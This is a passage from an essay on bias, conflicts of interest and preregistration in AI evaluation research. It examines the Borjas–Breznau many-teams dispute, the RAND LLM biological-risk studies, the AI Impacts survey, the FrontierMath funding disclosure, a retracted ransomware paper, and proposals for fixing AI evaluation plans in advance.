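*Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science*, published by The Loop, describes a multiverse with more than 3.6 billion estimated regression coefficients (numbers that express how much one thing changes with another) on just four topics. Even a multiverse of that size only covers choices that someone thought to vary. Rerunning the office benchmark sixteen ways would not show whether the institute had avoided tasks that models do poorly on.

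### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

All this assumes that ideology can influence an analysis, which is hard to prove because nobody normally watches researchers at work. Borjas and Breznau made a well-known attempt using an earlier experiment that Breznau had organized with Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke. In it, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs such as health care and housing. Before the teams started, the organizers asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams first reproduced an older study of 17 European countries that had found no effect, then extended it however they thought best.

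Researchers produced 1,253 statistical models, and their estimates of how immigration affects support for social programs varied widely. At the 10th percentile of the estimates, a one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population cut support by about 7 percentage points. At the 90th percentile, it raised support by about 5.

Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. The average estimate was +1.4 points for the pro-immigration teams, −0.8 for the moderates and −1.9 for the anti-immigration teams, so the raw gap between the extremes was only 3.3 points. The groups differed more in their share of negative, statistically significant estimates, which was 11.9 percent for the anti-immigration teams and 2.8 percent for the pro-immigration teams. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience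 and size, the gap between the average estimates grew to 8.5 points (standard error 3.1), the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

They traced about two thirds of this gap to five choices:

- whether to combine attitudes to different programs into one measure;
- whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants living in a country or as the number arriving each year;
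- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include every available country;
- whether to include the 2016 wave of the survey.

In the invented benchmark, each choice added a fixed number of points. In the immigration study, no single choice made much difference, but certain combinations did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest estimates on average, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. We can't tell from the data whether anyone did this deliberately. Borjas and Breznau suggest an innocent explanation, that researchers have limited time and stop looking once they reach a result that makes a good story. Other participants also scored each team's modeling plan without seeing its results, and gave the moderate teams' plans the best marks.

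The original experiment's organizers had concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation. Their preferred analysis compared teams that had made the same modeling choices. If ideology acts through those choices, as Borjas and Breznau argue, this comparison removes the effect it was meant to detect.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They argue that the effect depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect is no longer statistically significant. It also disappears when they measure the outcome and weight the teams as the original experiment did.

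Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the four teams dropped out because Borjas and Breznau compared teams with others of the same disciplinary makeup, and each of these four was alone in its category. It also reports that Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis, and that ideology made no detectable difference in 81 of them. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants of it.

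Borjas and Breznau had run their own multiverse of 883 versions, and ideology was significant at the 10 percent level in 88.2 percent of them. Each side found that a large majority of versions supported its view, because each decided which versions were defensible. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error false and say that nothing in the comment requires a correction.

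The dispute remains open, but the critics have the stronger case so far. An effect that appears only after adjusting for discipline, and disappears when four of 71 teams are added back, is too fragile to cite as proof that ideology shifts results by a known amount. Ideology may still have an influence, since an experiment with only nine anti-immigration teams could easily have missed a modest one. Borjas and Breznau themselves call their evidence exploratory. The comment also does not overturn the finding that competent teams with the same data can reach opposite answers, which is enough reason to run a multiverse analysis on a disputed AI result.

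Smith, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, suggests that Borjas wrote the paper to excuse his own record of errors by implying that everyone engineers results. The four missing teams are a good objection to the paper whatever his motive.

### The House letter and the RAND report

In December 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees, three Republicans and three Democrats, wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute, which was about to fund outside research. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), they complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (DailyAI,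 2023) quotes the harshest passage, in which they accuse organizations of hiding behind secrecy, making claims without evidence, producing research that can't be reproduced, citing work that hasn't been robustly reviewed, and using tests that lack construct validity (they don't measure what they are supposed to).

These complaints are all about method. In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a RAND report as an example of research without academic peer review. RAND had published it that October as a preliminary study of whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help someone plan a biological attack. RAND's newsletter item *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) said that the models could produce worrying material, but that it remained to be seen whether this was a new threat beyond what was already online.

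Techno Artists News' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a repost of a Politico article, quotes RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick as saying that the committee had misrepresented RAND's report. She said the report had gone through RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review, and that the studies it cited had also passed peer review.

RAND published its final results the following month in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one three-person team had only the internet and two teams also had an LLM. Three extra teams with less relevant experience also had LLMs. Each team spent up to seven weeks writing a plan, and eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. Plans written with an LLM did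 not score statistically significantly better than plans written without one.

The lawmakers' complaints hold up unevenly against the two reports together:

| Complaint | Does it hold against RAND? |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the claims | Mostly not. RAND called its early findings preliminary and then ran a controlled test. |
| Nobody can reproduce the work | Partly. RAND published the design and the scoring scale but called the models only "LLM A" and "LLM B". |
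| Secrecy | Partly. RAND withheld details that could help an attacker, which is a good reason but still prevents outside checks. |
| Tests that measure the wrong thing | Partly. Experts judged plans on paper, and nobody tested whether a team could carry one out. |
| No robust review | Mostly not. RAND named its reviewers, including a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, but it ran the review itself. |

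The lawmakers did not mention effective altruism, but some of the press did. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023), an earlier version of the Politico story, described RAND as having ties to tech billionaires and the "controversial" movement. It reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz finances, and counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior scientist Jeff Alstott among effective altruists. DailyAI wrote that RAND's "fearmongering" made more sense if you "follow the money". Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) covered the same letter without mentioning the movement or its funding.

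In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz made a charge that was more purely about motive. In a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he listed RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy and Matheny's seat on a trust that oversees Anthropic, and connected RAND's work on AI policy with censorship of conservatives. He did not dispute how RAND had run any test, so RAND could not have answered him by improving its tests.

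RAND's record is fairly strong evidence against the claim that it only publishes alarming results. Alstott, one of the people whose supposed lean worried critics, oversaw the group of projects that included the biosecurity study, which had a reassuring result. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* reported that result and noted that the experts had not considered any of the plans viable. A year later, another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion about newer models. The two findings are compatible, since the earlier study, by Mouton and colleagues, tested models from summer 2023 and warned that the technology was changing fast.

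The reassuring study also had weaknesses, and the test of reversing the result applies to it too. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) noted that a study with so few data points can detect only large differences, and that reducing plans to numbers may hide important differences in why they failed. Mouton and colleagues admitted that differences between the teams probably mattered far more than access to an LLM. But RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), written for newsletter readers, said the results suggested that current LLMs "do not increase" the risk, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference among 15 teams. Anyone who thought the October report was too weak to justify alarm should also have thought the January report was too weak to justify RAND's claim.

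### The AI Impacts survey

The AI Impacts survey faced complaints about both motive and method. Katja Grace answered suspicions about its effective altruist funding by pointing to her own published case against AI causing extinction and to her colleagues' range of views. That answer applies the check of whether someone has published against their own lean. She also told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether researchers are worried about this risk. Her answer makes a deliberate slant less likely, but readers can't judge the survey's questions by it.

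The survey's own design provides better evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned respondents different wordings of the same question to measure the effect of wording, which turned out to be large. Respondents collectively gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date moved to 2116, though the two events sound almost the same. Respondents who had to name the year in which the first event would have a 50 percent chance put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of those who had to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

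Critics are right that the answers depend on the wording, but there is little sign that AI Impacts used this to make the risk look larger. The median in the headlines comes from a question about the chance that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome that bad. The upper figure implies that the median was at least 10 percent under one wording, so the 5 percent in the headlines was not the most alarming figure available.

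Thomas Dietterich objects to questions that take superhuman machines for granted, but this one doesn't. Tim van Erven's complaint about vagueness does apply. Respondents who gave 5 percent may have been thinking of a killer virus, a slow loss of political control or both, and we can't tell which from their answers. This makes the number hard to interpret, but doesn't obviously bias it up or down.

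Margaret Mitchell's complaint about who answered the survey is the most serious. Only about 14 percent of the invited researchers took part, and about half of them gave an estimate of 5 percent or more. The share among everyone invited would be about 7 percent if none of the others would have done so, and 93 percent if all of them would have. The true share is surely somewhere between, but the response rate alone does not narrow the range. Field had a response rate of about 10 percent in a similar survey and warned that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

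A self-selected group can give very different answers. When researchers put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk, the average answer was 50.5 percent. The wording and date also differed, so self-selection was not the only cause. There is some evidence that the choice of conferences matters little. Grace and colleagues expanded their pool from two publication venues to six and found no notable effect on opinion, although none of the six specializes in AI ethics.

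The best way to check whether nonresponse skewed a survey is to follow up with some of the people who didn't reply. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an attempt to do this in an older survey of experts, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had refused to answer because he considered the questionnaire "biased". The researchers picked 28 nonrespondents at random and pressed them by email, but only three answered. None was clearly more skeptical than the original respondents, though three answers are very weak evidence. A team with more money could pay a random sample of a few hundred nonrespondents to answer just the extinction question.

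Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done any careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues largely agree, and write that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. His objection is therefore a good one when the survey is cited as a measurement of the danger, but it is weaker when the survey is cited as evidence of what AI researchers think, which is what AI Impacts set out to find. Critics who reject the survey even as evidence of researchers' opinions should also stop citing its reassuring results, because those come from the same people. One such result is that 68.3 percent of respondents considered good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

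## Disclosing money, access and affiliations

Most readers can't rerun an analysis, but anyone can ask who paid for it, so authors do better to disclose their funding and other ties before a critic raises them. A funder may also own the test material or see the answers in advance, and an author may advise a company that profits from the finding. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, kept quiet about OpenAI's connection to a benchmark that researchers still use. MIT researchers and a security company, whose connection was partly visible, published a paper that reported a figure with almost no evidence for it.

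### FrontierMath

Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. The best AI models at the time solved no more than 2 percent of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2 percent. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most of the mathematicians had reportedly believed that only Epoch would use their problems.

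In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and had both the questions and nearly all the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November launch but got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them were never told. Some might have refused the work if they had known, so they had a claim to the information regardless of how it affected the benchmark's reputation.

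Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the institute should have pushed harder for openness. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and this one covered only training. A developer with the answers can still score every experimental version of a model and keep whichever changes raise the score, which tunes the model to the benchmark without training on it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this.

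Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu spoke of the set as if it already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the institute was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until the holdout test was done.

A holdout set of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage from OpenAI's access. Suppose a model solves 25 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If the access gave it no help, it should solve about 12 of the holdout problems, though chance could easily make that anything from 7 to 18. A model that could really solve only 10 percent would solve about 5, which would usually be low enough to stand out. A model that could really solve 20 percent would solve about 10, which is hard to distinguish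 from the 12 expected if access gave no help.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the result of over 25 percent came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use a great deal of computing power on each problem. The public version used less, which could explain the difference. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, although headlines left it out. The advertised number overstated what customers would get, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's access to the problems contributed to the gap.

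### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both. It has largely done so. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch's current page for the hardest problems, has a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, includes a similar notice. These notices are better than a line in the acknowledgments, because most people who see a benchmark score never open the original paper.

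Epoch AI also lists its donors and clients, and *Funders* gives a sum and a date for nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose grants to RAND drew complaints from the press and Senator Cruz. Its listed gifts since June 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96 percent of all donations with a stated amount, and include $22.7 million given in October 2026. Jaan Tallinn, another funder whom critics associate with the doomers, gave $600,000.

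Epoch's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the UK government, but it doesn't publish what they paid. Readers can therefore work out how much Epoch depends on a foundation linked to effective altruism, but not how much it depends on OpenAI, whose tie to Epoch caused the trouble. Epoch could fix this by publishing the amounts, or at least each client's share of its income. It also discloses that it invests in AI and semiconductor stocks, which many people would not have guessed.

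OpenAI remains a client and appears on the 2026 list for an audit of FrontierMath's data. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. These errors probably affected the accuracy of the scores more than OpenAI's money did, and no funding disclosure would have exposed them.

### The ransomware paper

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of 2,811 ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker belonged to a cybersecurity research group at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and their two coauthors worked for Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity software.

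To get the figure, Siegel and colleagues labeled eight ransomware groups as users of AI, then counted all 2,272 attacks those groups had carried out. They did not check whether AI had played a part in any particular attack, so all of a group's attacks would have counted even if it had used a chatbot only once, to polish an email.

The total is also strange. A table elsewhere in the paper lists ten groups that the researchers associated with AI, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The "total recorded" attacks therefore seem to leave out every other ransomware group. If so, the 80.83 percent is only the share of those ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them.

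The evidence for the labels is no better. For LockBit, the most active group, the researchers cited CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, a US government advisory from June 2023, which can't show how LockBit worked in 2024. For Akira, they cited a web page with a headline about attacks the group was "poised to unleash" in 2025. They had a more relevant source for FunkSec, which accounted for 74 attacks, or 2.6 percent of the total. It was a report by the security firm Check Point whose title describes the group as "powered by AI".

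Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, called the paper "almost complete nonsense". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), he objected that it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI, which he said was untrue and unsupported by any evidence. He also pointed out that it described Emotet as AI-driven, though he said that malware had not existed for many years. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

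Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, criticized the paper's definition. As Hutchins read it, the paper counted any group known to use AI "for anything in any capacity" and never explained how its authors knew. He said he had personally tracked many of the named groups and that they did not use AI.

Critics also objected to the authors' ties. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* lists Siegel and the cryptography professor Debayan Gupta as advisers. The paper's title page showed that two authors worked for Safe Security, but for Siegel it listed only his MIT posts. Beaumont complained that the advisory roles were not disclosed, and Techzine added that Safe Security was funding the collaboration. The paper recommends AI tools that measure a company's cyber risk, citing in support a blog post from Safe Security, which sells such tools.

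MIT Sloan took the paper down in late 2025 and posted a note that its authors were updating it after "recent reviews". Siegel said its main points were that criminals' use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. The first point may well be true, but the paper contained no sound measurement of it. The school also retitled its own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which now has an editor's note mentioning that references to the paper have been removed. Neither note corrects the 80 percent figure for readers who had already repeated it.

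The paper's counting and sources were reason enough for Beaumont and Hutchins to dismiss it, whether or not its authors had ties to Safe Security. Someone who rejected it only because a security company had helped write it would have been right by luck, since they would have made the same objection to a careful study. The ties should still have been disclosed, because an editor at MIT Sloan who knew that a coauthor advised the company might have asked how it decided which gangs used AI.

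### What to disclose, to whom and when

Both cases involved several kinds of tie, which different people needed to know about at different times.

| Tie | Who needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid, how much and for what | Contributors and readers | Before contributors agree to help; on the first page of the report |
| Who owns the test material and can restrict its use | Contributors and developers of competing models | Before they take part |
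| Who saw the questions or the answers before the test | Everyone who sees the score | Next to the score, wherever it appears |
| Advisory posts, shares and job offers | The host institution, reviewers and readers | Before review; on the title page |
| Who could delay, edit or block publication | Readers | In the report itself |

Authors can most easily refuse a secrecy clause before signing. If a contract already forbids naming the funder, they can usually still write that an AI company paid for the work and that they are not free to name it. That disclosure would have spared Epoch much of the anger in January 2025, since readers would have known to ask about access. Authors should also describe access precisely. "Support in creating the benchmark" could mean money, advice or computing time, and readers could not tell from it that OpenAI owned the questions and had most of the answers.

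### Paying for independent tests

An organization that avoids company money needs other funding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and the safety arguments of the companies that build them, has told potential donors that it has never accepted payment from a leading AI company for running an evaluation. This removes the most obvious reason to go easy on a company, since an evaluator that depends on fees knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh, even if nobody says so.

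METR discloses what the rule does not cover. Companies give it free access to their models, and without that access it could do much less. It is open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they are not senior decision-makers and their donations make up less than half of its funding. That limit is generous, since many of these employees own shares in their employers. METR also competes with the companies for staff, so its researchers may have friends, or a future job, at the companies they assess. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, which makes them better informed but also brings them closer to the company.

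METR has to raise the rest of the money from donors, and it appealed to them on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone who thinks the movement exaggerates the danger of AI will find that suspicious. Epoch also lists METR as a client, because METR hired it in 2025 to help build a software engineering benchmark. That is an ordinary way to divide specialist work, but it fits the House committee's complaint that the field is self-referential.

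Refusing company money makes a charge of conflict of interest harder to sustain, but it doesn't weaken a charge of ideological bias and may strengthen it. A company that dislikes METR's findings can object to its donors, but it can't easily claim that a competitor paid for them. Epoch takes money from both companies and donors, so it has to face both charges, though its clients have opposing interests. Google DeepMind and xAI would gain nothing from a benchmark that favored OpenAI.

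Government funding doesn't remove the suspicion of bias either, because a state has its own interest in who appears to be ahead in AI, as the dispute over CAISI's DeepSeek evaluations showed. It is probably best for several evaluators with different kinds of funders to test the same models and publish separately. If a donor-funded nonprofit and a company's paid contractor reach the same result, a critic who alleges bias has to explain it differently for each.

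### How disclosure changes belief

The best-known experiment on funding disclosure comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American internists summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs, and 269 responded. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (a government agency), or named no funder.

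The physicians recognized which trials were rigorous, but when a drug company had funded a trial, they rated it as less rigorous, trusted its results less and were less willing to prescribe the drug. These effects were about the same size for strong trials as for weak ones. The odds that a physician would prescribe a drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after a government-funded one.

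Some discount for funding is reasonable, because a funder can choose a convenient question or bury the trials that went badly, and a summary won't show either. But the physicians took the funder's name as evidence about the quality of the trial itself, which they could judge from the description. If readers of AI evaluations respond the same way, an honest funding statement will make a careful evaluation by an AI company or institute look less careful.

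Rigor still mattered more than the funding source. The odds of a prescription were about three times as high for a highly rigorous trial as for a moderately rigorous one, whereas naming a company as the funder cut the odds by about a third compared with naming no funder. A company that discloses its funding and also improves its method could therefore gain more credibility than it loses, at least with readers who understand the method.

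Experts who see the whole work may hardly react to disclosed conflicts of interest. In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues ran an experiment at a journal of emergency medicine with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the authors' full conflict statements gave nearly the same quality scores as those who did not. They may have judged the method on its merits, or they may have ignored a warning that should have made them look harder.

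The general public seems less forgiving. In a Pew survey, most Americans said industry funding lowers their trust in a finding. In one experiment, open data did not make up for people's distrust of private funding.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected people to discount their advice. The estimators discounted it, but not enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure. Researchers who have declared a funder might likewise feel free to be a little less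 careful, though estimating the value of coins in a jar is very different from publishing an evaluation.

On this evidence, disclosure does little by itself to make a result less biased, and it often makes people less likely to believe the result. The case for disclosure is that readers are entitled to the information, and that hiding it risks a greater loss of credibility. Suppose disclosing a funder would lower a report's credibility by 10 points on some scale, and being caught hiding it would lower it by 40. Secrecy then does less damage on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in four. Too many people know about a commissioned benchmark for the chance to be that low, and discovery would also damage the credibility of everything else the authors had published.

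### Declaring an ideology

Critics accuse researchers of belonging to movements as well as taking money, so researchers might declare both. Money is much easier to declare, because a grant has a payer, a date and an amount, while effective altruism has no membership list. A researcher who took a grant from one of its foundations, attended its conferences or merely agreed with some of its ideas could honestly deny being an effective altruist. Katja Grace's colleagues at AI Impacts had this problem.

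A rule about movements would also treat the factions unequally. Doomers often have named organizations, whereas someone who thinks that markets will sort AI out, or that the whole subject is hype, may have no group to declare. Readers would then see a label on only one side's work and might mistake the other side's for neutral.

Disclosing affiliations can also be dangerous. Cruz based his accusation against RAND on ties of this kind, and someone whose career depends on government funding would reasonably hesitate to publish a list of affiliations that the next administration might search.

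Even for journalists who cover AI, disclosure rules do not extend to beliefs. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* requires disclosure of financial and romantic ties but not of friendships, and the outlet does not let its staff own shares in the companies it covers. Friendships probably influence people at least as much as a small shareholding does, but nobody could make an honest and complete list of them.

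Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good and reports that its staff disagree about it. That is useful to know, but outsiders can't confirm it the way they can confirm a grant.

A better approach is for each author to declare facts that others can check, such as grants, fellowships, past employers, signed open letters and public pledges. Before the work starts, each author could also write down the result they expect and roughly how confident they are. The organizers of the immigration experiment similarly recorded every researcher's view of immigration law before the teams began. Skeptics with no movement to name would have to state their expectations like everyone else, which would remove much of the unfairness.

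Such a record makes some results more persuasive. If an author who put the chance of a dangerous capability at 80 percent reports that the model lacks it, a skeptical reader has good reason to take the result seriously. When a result matches the author's expectation, readers may suspect bias, but the record also lets them compare teams with different expectations and see whether each team tends to find what it expected. Authors could record a false expectation to look impartial, so these statements are most useful from people whose published forecasts would expose a false one.

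Opponents might still use the declaration against the researchers. The closest evidence comes from climate science and is fairly reassuring. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by an invented climate scientist, who either reported a finding or argued for some action. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Nobody seems to have run the same test with AI researchers, and the word "doomer" may hurt credibility more than a policy opinion does. A plain sentence such as "two of the four authors signed an open letter calling for slower AI development" gives critics the same information without the insulting label.

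## Fixing the analysis in advance: preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before seeing the data. It would have helped the institute with the office benchmark. The institute published the most favorable of sixteen defensible versions, and nobody could tell whether it had chosen that version beforehand or after looking at all sixteen.

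The order matters because chance alone produces some impressive results. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that extreme less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses and there is no real effect, each has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Someone with an ideological bias wants a result in a particular direction. Only half of false positives point that way, but the chance of getting at least one of those is still 1 − 0.975^20, or 40 percent.

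Different analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the chance of at least one false positive is usually lower than 64 percent, though still above 5. A researcher who announces 20 tests in advance can correct for this by using a significance threshold of 0.25 percent for each, which brings that chance back to about 5 percent. Readers who see only the one test that gave a significant result can't make that correction.

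### How preregistration and registered reports work

An ordinary preregistration has four steps:

1. The researchers write down their hypothesis, how much data they will collect, what they will exclude and which test will decide the matter.
2. They upload the plan to a registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records the date and time.
3. They collect the data and run the planned analysis.
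4. They report the result, list every departure from the plan, and label anything else they tried as exploratory.

*The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020) explains that a preregistered plan guards against three habits. Researchers can't invent a hypothesis to fit the results, because the hypothesis is already public. They can't keep adjusting the sample or the exclusions until the result becomes significant (p-hacking). And they can't measure ten outcomes and report only the two that worked.

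Researchers can still leave a disappointing study unpublished, and journals can still reject it for being dull. A registered report addresses both problems. The researchers send a journal their plan before collecting any data, so reviewers can criticize it while it can still be changed. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. If an AI company submitted a plan this way and then withheld the result, the journal's editors would at least know it was missing.

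Neither method stops researchers from choosing a slanted question. The institute could have preregistered 200 office tasks that it already knew AI models did well. Reviewers of a registered report might have objected to the tasks, but nobody has to approve an ordinary preregistration. Researchers can also keep registered plans private, so they could register several and reveal only the one that gave the result they wanted.

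### What an AI evaluation plan has to fix

A plan for an AI evaluation needs more detail than a plan for a typical psychology experiment, because the testers control so much of how the system performs. The institute could have written a plan like this one. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes.)

| What to fix | What the institute could have written |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and settings, and which model replaces it if the company withdraws it |
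| Tasks and exclusions | All 200 tasks, minus any whose answers turn up in a web search before the test |
| Prompting effort | Two engineers spend 20 hours each improving the instructions, on 40 practice tasks that don't count |
| Attempts | One per task for the main result, with the best of three reported separately |
| Token budget | 200,000 tokens per task, after which the attempt fails |
| Scoring | No partial credit. If a worker gives up, only the tasks that worker attempted count |
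| Unwelcome result | If the model leads by less than 5 points, we will say that it did not clearly beat the workers |

Under this plan the institute would have announced a 5-point win for the workers instead of a 12-point win for the model. Some of these choices are debatable, and a plan that gave partial credit would also have been defensible. But the institute would have had to choose a plan before it knew which one helped its case.

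*norregel* (2026), a benchmark about dates and amounts in Norwegian law, fixed its list of models, questions and analysis code in advance, along with a limit of 16,384 output tokens for models reached over the internet. It reports that every run finished at the first attempt and that none were discarded. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) included a rule for which benchmarks to admit and a digital fingerprint of every script, and the analysis stops if a script no longer matches.

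Scoring needs particular care because graders often work from written instructions that are easy to reword. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which tested three leading models, locked its predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and judging scripts before producing any data. The researchers' rule was to leave the original file unchanged even if they later found a flaw in a criterion. They kept the file in a version history, which shows every change, but an outside registry is better evidence because the owner of a version history can rewrite it.

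### When the model is already available

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. A drug company can't see the results of a trial before any patient has taken the drug, but anyone can query a released AI model in private, adjust the prompts until it gives the answer they want, and then register those prompts as the plan. *norregel* published the plan for its second run 79 seconds before the pilot began. The time stamp shows that the plan came before those runs, but it can't rule out earlier private tests. The researchers also disclosed that they had already seen the results of their first run, which used the same questions.

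For *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the researchers registered their plan after seeing one model's scores on two benchmarks. They disclosed this in the registration and also reported missing their target for how closely two graders agreed. Such disclosures let readers judge how much of preregistration's protection has been lost, but they don't restore it.

A journal can also take months to review a plan, and by then a company may have replaced the model. Deciding in advance how much effort testers will make is even harder, since they can always try a better prompt, more attempts or new tools. A finding that a model can't do something dangerous holds only for the effort they made. If a plan forbids them to improve a bad prompt, they may miss a real danger, so a strict plan can bias the results toward finding the model safe.

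Testers can probably best address the problem of effort by registering a time budget and a stopping rule instead of the final prompts. They can try anything on practice tasks until the hours run out, then freeze the prompts and open a sealed set of test tasks once. If they compare several models, each should get the same budget. The result is a claim about what a model can do with, say, 40 hours of expert help, and a critic who thinks 40 hours is too few can repeat the test with more.

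*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around the problem of private testing. Researchers develop the whole procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model that comes out. They can't have tuned the prompts to that model, because it didn't exist when they registered them. The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether any new release qualifies.

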